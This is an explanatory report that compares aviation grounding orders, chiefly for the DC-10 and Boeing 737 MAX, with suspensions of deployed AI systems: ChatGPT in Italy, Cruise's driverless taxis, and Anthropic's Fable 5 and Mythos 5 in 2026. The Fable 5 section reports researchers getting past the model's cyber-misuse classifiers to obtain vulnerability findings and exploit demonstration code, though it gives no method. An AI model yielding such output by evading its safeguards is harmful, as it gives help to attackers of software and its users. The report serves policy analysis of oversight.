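# Aircraft grounding orders as a model for the emergency suspension of AI systems

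## How aviation authorities ground an aircraft type

A grounding order is a binding order from an aviation authority that bars all aircraft of a type, or a defined part of that fleet, from flying. The authority can issue one within hours, without court approval, and before anyone knows why an aircraft crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has this power in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar one.

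In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order made it a practical question whether a government should be able to halt a deployed AI model as an aviation authority halts a fleet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gave a complete account of when it may start again. Aviation law has had rules on stopping and restarting for decades, and a court has tested some of them.

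A grounding order differs from a ground stop. On 13 November 2026 the FAA held departures across the United States for about five hours. Sources told CBS News, for *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), that an update to the air traffic control network had caused a reboot, a crash and an outage. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover from nationwide ground stop* (2026). A ground stop keeps every aircraft down, whatever its condition, because the system that guides them has a problem, while a grounding order applies to one design and leaves all others flying. An American court decided a case on much the same distinction in 1981.

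### From type certificate to airworthiness directive

An aviation authority can ground hundreds of aircraft with one document because they all depend on the same design approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates* (2019), the head of the FAA issues a type certificate after finding that a design performs properly and meets the minimum safety standards. A production certificate then lets the manufacturer build duplicates. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues after finding that the aircraft conforms to the type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. A serious doubt about the design therefore applies to every aircraft of that type.

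Authorities usually act on a doubt about an aircraft's safety by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding instruction to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. This test does not mention the cause of the condition. An operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. Operators may propose a different remedy, but may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. The FAA can also permit a flight to a repair base.

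Most airworthiness directives take time to issue. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that an internal review board weighs the evidence and that the agency typically publishes a proposal before the final rule. An emergency directive skips the proposal and binds operators as soon as they receive it. It grounds the fleet if it forbids further flight until an inspection or repair.

### The emergency power

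The Administrator also has a broader power that does not depend on the directive system. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* (49 U.S.C. 46105(c)), an Administrator who "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety, and that it requires immediate action, may issue orders at once, with or without notice and without following the procedures that normally bind federal agencies. One official's opinion is enough to use this power, but the order must include the findings of fact behind it, and the Administrator must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. A companion provision, 49 U.S.C. 40113(a), contains the general authority to investigate and issue orders.

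The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, is a good example of a grounding order. Daniel Elwell, then Acting Administrator, signed the order, which is barely two pages long. Aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing but could not take off again. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. The order had no end date and stayed in force until the Administrator determined that the emergency no longer required it.

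The FAA does not need a judge's approval before it grounds an aircraft type. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section, anyone with a substantial interest in the order then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals, which may suspend the order for good cause, change it or set it aside. But the court must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. A manufacturer or airline that believes its aircraft are safe therefore has to argue its case while the fleet is grounded, and largely on facts the FAA has compiled.

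The argument for this arrangement is that grounding a safe aircraft does much less harm than leaving a dangerous one in service, because an authority can lift a grounding but cannot undo a crash. Aubrey Robinson, a federal judge, made a similar point in 1979, when a passengers' association asked him to make the FAA ground the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. People who flew could suffer "irreparable damage", he said in remarks quoted in Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, while "all the airlines lose is money." This slightly understates the harm of a grounding, which also strands passengers and freight.

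In the EU, EASA issues airworthiness directives on nearly the same two-part test, and it does not wait for investigators to find a cause either. In its 737 MAX directive, EASA noted that the investigation was still at an early stage and reasoned that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events".

### Whose decision counts abroad

Aircraft cross borders, so aviation authorities divide the work. The state of design is the country whose authority certified the design and is responsible for its continuing safety. The United States is the state of design for Boeing aircraft, and EASA fills this role for Airbus on behalf of the EU's member states. Other authorities mostly follow the state of design. The FAA, for instance, usually issues directives on foreign-made aircraft after the foreign authority has made a safety determination.

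The country where an aircraft is registered issues that aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, requires other countries to recognise the certificate if the requirements for issuing it meet the treaty's minimum standards. But each country controls its own airspace, and Article 9(b) lets it temporarily prohibit flying over all or part of its territory in an emergency or for public safety, as long as it treats the aircraft of all other states alike.

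The DC-10 raised the question of whether a country that has lost confidence in an aircraft type may keep out another country's aircraft of that type when the other country still has confidence in it.

### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine, and the pylon that attached it to the wing, on take-off from Chicago. The engine severed hydraulic and electrical lines as it tore loose, some of the surfaces that increase the left wing's lift retracted, and the wing stalled. All 271 people on board died.

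The FAA took narrower steps before grounding the type. Judge Roger Robb set out the sequence in the D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). On 28 May the FAA ordered inspections of the pylon mounts. Inspectors found cracks on other aircraft, and the next day the FAA ordered more thorough inspections and kept US DC-10s on the ground until these were complete. By 2 June the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had linked a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. Mechanics were using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit, although McDonnell Douglas recommended taking the engine off first. The FAA's Administrator, Langhorne Bond, then grounded only the aircraft that had been maintained this way.

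On the evening of 5 June the FAA confirmed that the first inspections had missed cracks in two more American Airlines aircraft. It initially concluded that poor maintenance had not caused the cracks, but later reversed that judgement. At 2:20 a.m. on 6 June, Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate, and with it the airworthiness certificate of every DC-10 on the US register.

The FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979) gave the tentative reason that the aircraft "might not meet" the certification criteria. McDonnell Douglas called the decision "extreme and unwarranted", as Time reported. It objected that the defects had appeared only on the earliest of three versions, but the engine-and-pylon assembly was almost identical on all three, which weakened the objection.

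Bond ordered formal investigations of the design and of the airlines' maintenance. On 13 July, with three reports in hand, he found that the DC-10 met the criteria in the matters investigated, and he restored the certificate. The fleet had been grounded for 37 days over a design that the FAA eventually judged compliant. Whether that makes the order a mistake depends on what one expects of it. When Bond issued it on 6 June, he knew that cracks had gone undetected and that the first round of inspections was unreliable, and he had no settled explanation.

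The legal dispute was over foreign-registered aircraft. Suspending the US certificate did not stop DC-10s registered elsewhere from operating in the United States, so later on 6 June Bond issued a special regulation, SFAR 40, that banned all DC-10s from landing or taking off there. European authorities had provisionally suspended their own certificates and then worked out a joint inspection and maintenance programme, which a review board with representatives of 14 nations approved in Zurich on 18 June. Britain restored its certificates the next day, and other European states did the same. The United States still refused to let the aircraft in, citing Article 9(b), and several European airlines went to court.

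The D.C. Circuit ruled for the challengers, holding that the FAA had violated Article 33 by issuing SFAR 40, and so had also violated the federal statute that requires it to respect US treaty obligations. Robb wrote that one country may question another's airworthiness judgement only on the ground that the other has not observed the minimum standards, which Bond had never alleged. If the government wanted to rely on such a failing, "it must grasp that nettle". The court also found that Article 9(b) did not justify the ban, reading it to let a country close its airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, but not to exclude one type because it doubts the design.

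The judgment did not affect the grounding of American DC-10s. It also left open what may be the government's best argument, that a foreign certificate loses its basis once the state of design suspends the underlying type certificate. The court did not need to resolve this because nothing in the record showed that the foreign authorities had relied on the US certificate, and the British had demanded additional evidence of their own. The ruling came about two years after the ban had ended, so it did not return any aircraft to service.

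The FAA tried again anyway in 2019, with an order that covered every 737 MAX in US territory, whoever operated it. Foreign airlines presumably had little reason to sue, because regulators in dozens of countries had already grounded the type (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019).

### Five groundings compared

Authorities have since grounded other types, mostly by emergency directives that left the type certificate in force. The table does not include the 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX.

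| Aircraft and date | Trigger | Known at the time | Aircraft affected | Duration | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, June 1979 | Engine and pylon separation, 271 dead on board | Cracks in several pylon mounts; maintenance suspected, design in doubt | About 138 in the US, plus foreign aircraft flying there | 37 days | FAA finding that the design met certification criteria |
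| Boeing 787, January 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | Lithium-ion batteries had overheated; no cause | 6 in the US, about 50 worldwide | About three months | Redesigned battery installation |
| 737 MAX 9, January 2024 | Door plug blown out in flight, no deaths | The panel had come off; no cause | 171 | About three weeks | Inspection of each aircraft by an approved method |
| MD-11, November 2025 | Engine and pylon separation, 15 dead | The engine had left the wing; no cause | About 50 at UPS and FedEx, the main operators | Months; FedEx flying again by late June 2026 | Inspection and any repairs by an approved method |
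| Airbus A320 family, November 2025 | Sudden pitch-down in flight | Airbus suspected that solar radiation had corrupted flight-control data; investigation open | About 6,000 | Hours to days for most aircraft | Change of software or replacement of the computer |

Authorities issued all of these orders before investigators had established a cause. The A320 order comes closest to an exception, because Airbus already had a suspected mechanism and a remedy when EASA issued its directive. In the other cases, the authority knew what had failed but not why. It had reason to think that other aircraft of the same type might share the fault, which is enough under the two-part test, even if no one has died.

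None of the orders expired on a set date. Each aircraft or type returned to service once somebody had shown the authority that the danger was under control, which did not require explaining its cause. In the clearest case, airlines resumed 787 flights in the spring of 2013 while investigators were still looking for the origin of the battery failures, because Boeing had redesigned the installation to contain a fire whatever started it. The length of a grounding therefore depends on how hard the remedy is. Most A320s needed only an earlier version of their software, and airlines fixed most of the fleet over a weekend.

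A UPS MD-11 freighter crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing the three people on board and twelve on the ground. The FAA grounded the type within days and soon extended the order to the few remaining DC-10s. The NTSB traces the accident to a fractured bearing, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de.

Blame is still in dispute. The Associated Press' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026) reported from the investigators' files that UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have revealed the problem, although Boeing had recommended them years earlier. UPS says Boeing's guidance led it not to adopt them (Betz, 2026, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*).

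FedEx had MD-11s back in service by late June 2026 without having to wait for the two companies to settle this, though the grounding had hurt its latest quarterly results, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026). One of those planes has since overrun a runway in Miami. FedEx plans to retire its MD-11s by 2032 and has ordered 16 new Boeing freighters, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

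## The Boeing 737 MAX, from certification to return to service

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed all 189 people on board, and grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 more. By then, the FAA's own staff had estimated that the design would cause more crashes, and dozens of other authorities had already suspended the aircraft's flights. This is an unusually well documented case of an authority hesitating to use its power to ground an aircraft.

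### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing developed the MAX as an update of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

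The MAX has two sensors that measure angle of attack, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that reading was falsely high, the software pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

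A crew could stop MCAS by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser. Pilots had done so on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, after a colleague travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning. That crew also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

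The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces that omission to March 2016. Boeing's managers had just approved a stronger version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

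Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not react in time. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The ten-second finding appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA or airlines.

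Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

### Delegated certification and the charge of capture

US law allows the FAA to delegate testing and inspection to qualified private parties. Under delegated certification, some Boeing employees made safety findings on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office supervised them and kept some decisions for itself, but it delegated a large share of the findings on the MAX.

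Some of these employees noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, a delegated employee raised concerns about faulty readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns and the FAA did not hear about them. At least four knew of the ten-second simulator result, and the House committee found no sign that any of them had reported it. Another had agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated employees, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

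The committee's staff concluded that the FAA had suffered "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Their most direct evidence was that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing on lightning protection for a different aircraft, the 787. They also cited a survey in which 43 percent of responding FAA safety staff thought the agency delegated too much. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety during both crashes, had worked for the industry's trade association, though he was away from the agency for most of the MAX's certification.

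The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, was milder in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate to gain access to expertise, and found that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays engaged. The FAA had not stayed engaged on MCAS. It had "inadequate awareness" of the software and could not independently assess the checks that Boeing proposed. The panel also found that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical matters.

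The House committee's two senior Republicans made a similar argument in a statement carried by AJOT, a transport trade publication. They said the FAA had followed its certification process, but that the agency and Boeing had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions.

Neither report came from a neutral body, since one political party's staff wrote the House report and the FAA itself commissioned the international review. But they agree on the main point about MCAS, that the FAA did not understand what it was approving. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found this, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. FAA flight-test staff knew of the 2016 change, but key certification engineers did not.

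Capture therefore explains the approval of MCAS less well than it explains the 787 decision. Engineers who had never heard of the redesign could not have overlooked its dangers as a favour to Boeing, though capture may help explain why the FAA asked so few questions. A shortage of expertise is a reason to delegate work to Boeing's engineers, but it does not excuse leaving them without a protected way to raise concerns with the FAA. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general had concluded that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure these engineers' independence.

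Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the regulations were inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as aircraft systems grow more complex, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

### The estimate of fifteen crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves on its own. The FAA could have used the directive to forbid flight instead. By then it had decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS, as its Administrator, Stephen Dickson, later confirmed in writing to the House committee.

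On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a redesign the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, even with the emergency directive in force. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a fleet life of 30 years, and that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation.

Fifteen crashes in 30 years is one every two years, or 0.5 a year. But only 387 MAXs were in service by March 2019, about a twelfth of the assumed fleet. If the risk was the same for each aircraft in each year, the rate for those 387 was:

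0.5 × 387 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.04 crashes a year

That is one crash in about 25 years, or roughly a one percent chance of a crash in any three months. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 97 days after the FAA made its estimate. This may have been very bad luck, but more likely the estimate was far too low. The assumption about pilots is the most likely cause, since Boeing's own test pilot had failed to react in time.

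The low short-term risk helps explain why the aircraft kept flying. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots in November that a fix might take about six weeks. Until then the FAA relied on flight crews. Bahrami told the committee's staff that pilots "are part of the system" and that the agency counted on them to do certain things. In February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

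Dickson, who took office after the grounding, gave the committee another reason in December 2019, saying that the FAA had not known the root cause. His written answers weaken this defence because they show that the FAA already knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. That was more than the agency had known about the DC-10 or the 787 when it grounded them.

The inspector general later found that the FAA's risk assessment method lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations, according to a Reuters story by Shepardson. A National Academy of Sciences review also found gaps in training and expertise, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

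### Four days in March 2019

Foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA on Boeing aircraft. After the second crash, most of the large ones grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

| Date and time | Decision | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines grounds its four remaining MAXs | Loss of flight 302 about six minutes after take-off |
| 11 March, 10:00 UTC | Deadline for Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX | Two nearly new aircraft of the same type lost soon after take-off |
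| 11 March | FAA affirms that the MAX is airworthy | No data yet from which to draw conclusions |
| 11 March, about nine hours after China | Indonesia suspends its MAX fleet | Need to inspect the aircraft |
| 12 March, 19:00 UTC | EU suspension takes effect; Britain, Australia, Singapore and others also act that day | For the EU, similarities to the Lion Air data, no direct access to the investigation, and two fatal accidents to a new type in under six months |
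| 12 March, 22:10 UTC (6:10 p.m. in Washington) | FAA declines to ground | No systemic performance problem in its review, and no data from other authorities that would justify action |
| 13 March | Canada closes its airspace to the MAX | New satellite data suggesting a flight path like Lion Air's |
| 13 March, 19:00 UTC (3:00 p.m. in Washington) | FAA grounds the MAX | Refined satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site |

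On the evening of 12 March, Acting Administrator Elwell said that the FAA's review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning, Boeing staff showed Bahrami the two flight paths laid over each other. They also told him that investigators had found part of the wing-flap mechanism in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told the House committee that he then went to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet." President Trump announced the grounding shortly before the FAA did.

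The flap evidence supports the FAA's claim that it had a real technical doubt. According to the inspector general's findings, quoted by the aviation news site AVweb, officials had been receiving information about the aircraft's configuration that suggested the crash might not involve MCAS. The retracted part presumably removed that doubt.

Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the crashes looked alike, according to an Associated Press story republished by MarketBeat (2023). On 12 March, one engineer drafted a preliminary analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official said the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days. That is about 1.7 crashes a year, roughly 40 times the rate implied by the December estimate for the same number of aircraft.

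EASA and the FAA both lacked data from the Ethiopian investigation. EASA listed this among its reasons to suspend flights, while the FAA treated it as a reason to wait. The inspector general later found that the FAA's decision to wait "aligned with its typical processes", as CNN (2023) reported, but also called those processes outdated.

The FAA had a reason to be cautious, since an authority that grounds aircraft because two accidents look alike will sometimes ground a sound design. But its emergency power did not require it to wait for data. No MAX crashed during the three days it hesitated. The earlier decision to rely on pilots after the Lion Air crash had much graver consequences, because it left the unmodified software in service for four months.

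### Twenty months to return to service

The grounding lasted far longer than the six weeks that Boeing had suggested for a fix. The FAA (2022) listed three faults in MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser. In the revised software, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

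The long inspection also turned up problems that had played no part in the crashes. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update, although simulators had shown no such fault. In April Boeing disclosed two more software problems, one of which could have made the stabiliser move on its own, even without MCAS. Electrical wires ran too close together in about twelve places, creating a remote risk that a short circuit would leave the pilots unable to control the stabiliser. Boeing argued against moving the wires, but the FAA insisted. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked for years to avoid.

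On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted its order and issued a directive setting out the changes each aircraft needed before it could fly again. This time the agency made the compliance findings itself instead of delegating them to Boeing, according to inspector general findings reported by HSToday, a security news site. However, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that during recertification Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

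US airlines resumed passenger flights in December 2020. EASA conducted its own review and cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, with some conditions that differed from the FAA's. China's authority approved the design changes on 2 December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until 13 January 2023. They had to modify their aircraft and retrain their pilots first, and the pandemic had cut demand. The interruption in China lasted three years and ten months, including more than 13 months after the approval.

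### Costs and reform

The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. Indirect losses, including those from about 1,200 cancelled orders, exceeded $60 billion by the same estimate. These figures show how expensive it can be to discover a design fault after delivering hundreds of aircraft, but not all of the cost came from the grounding order, since Boeing would have had to compensate families and repair the aircraft anyway.

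Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on the agency's behalf. According to the trade site airfreight.news, it also strengthened staffing in the part of the FAA that oversees Boeing. In 2021, the FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to complete them by 2025.

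The MAX 9 door-plug accident of January 2024 happened because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held the plug in place. The design was not at fault, so the accident reveals little about whether the law had repaired design certification. It does show that the reforms had not secured good manufacturing or effective FAA supervision of it. The House committee had already published a 2018 warning about the same factory from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, who wrote to his general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". The FAA responded faster in 2024 than in 2019, grounding the affected aircraft the day after the accident.

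Developers of advanced AI models judge their own products with less outside control than Boeing faced. Boeing's delegated employees applied standards set by the FAA, which could take back any decision it had delegated. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether a model meets them, though they must report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Unlike Boeing's delegated employees, outside auditors do not depend on the developer for their careers, but the developer still hires them. The MAX case suggests that they will need access to unfavourable test results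 and the freedom to take them directly to a public authority.

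## Three suspensions of deployed AI systems

Public authorities have already ordered AI systems out of service under existing laws. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023, California used its driverless car permits against Cruise later that year, and the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in 2026. Of these three powers, only California's permit power was designed to keep the system in question safe.

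### ChatGPT in Italy, March to April 2023

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Il Foglio (2023) reported that the Garante's president had issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and that it would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month.

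Ten days earlier, ChatGPT had leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante opened its inquiry after press reports about the leak, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that the company did not check users' ages.

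The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done, according to IRIS Merlin. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy but kept the service running elsewhere.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the demands covered, among other things, the information OpenAI gave people, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for processing their data. OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

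The Garante continued to examine the underlying questions after it let the service return. In late 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million after concluding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of the 2023 leak and of not running an information campaign it had demanded that April, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026).

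That court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land reported that the court based its decision almost entirely on one procedural point, so the ruling did little to settle whether the training was lawful. Like the DC-10 ruling, the annulment came years after the restriction had ended.

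### Cruise in California, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about six metres.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

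One of the DMV's stated grounds was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a separate federal investigation of the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

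The missing part of the story mattered most for the rest of the fleet, because the other taxis ran the same software that had moved the car with a person beneath it. A human driver had caused the first collision, so without knowing about the second movement, the DMV could have taken the crash for an accident that Cruise's car had merely failed to avoid. The FAA had similarly lacked important information about MCAS.

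Of the three cases, this suspension is the closest match to an aircraft grounding, and Perez places it in the same administrative pattern. The DMV, a safety regulator, had approved Cruise's vehicles. After one accident gave it reason to doubt their shared design, it stopped the whole driverless fleet without waiting for a court. The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and retained the power to decide whether to grant it.

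The order applied only in California, but Cruise halted its driverless cars in other states two days later. It then recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

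Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with people on several sides. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

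At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had withdrawn both models by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

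#### An export law applied to a conversation

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a federal rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

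The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The law firm also pointed to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote access to software as an export.

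The main legal difficulty is that someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but never the model weights or the source code. The government would likely reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of those answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument a considerable stretch. Lawfare, however, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

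No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

#### The dispute over the evidence

On the night of the order, Anthropic made three objections in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). First, the government had given it only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Second, other public models could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do. Third, Anthropic believed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and no such process existed.

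Anthropic later published tests supporting the second objection. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If these results are right, an attacker could still do everything shown in Amazon's report with another model after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

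Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had obtained the kind of help that people defending software need every day.

Administration officials, by contrast, believed that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). One official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

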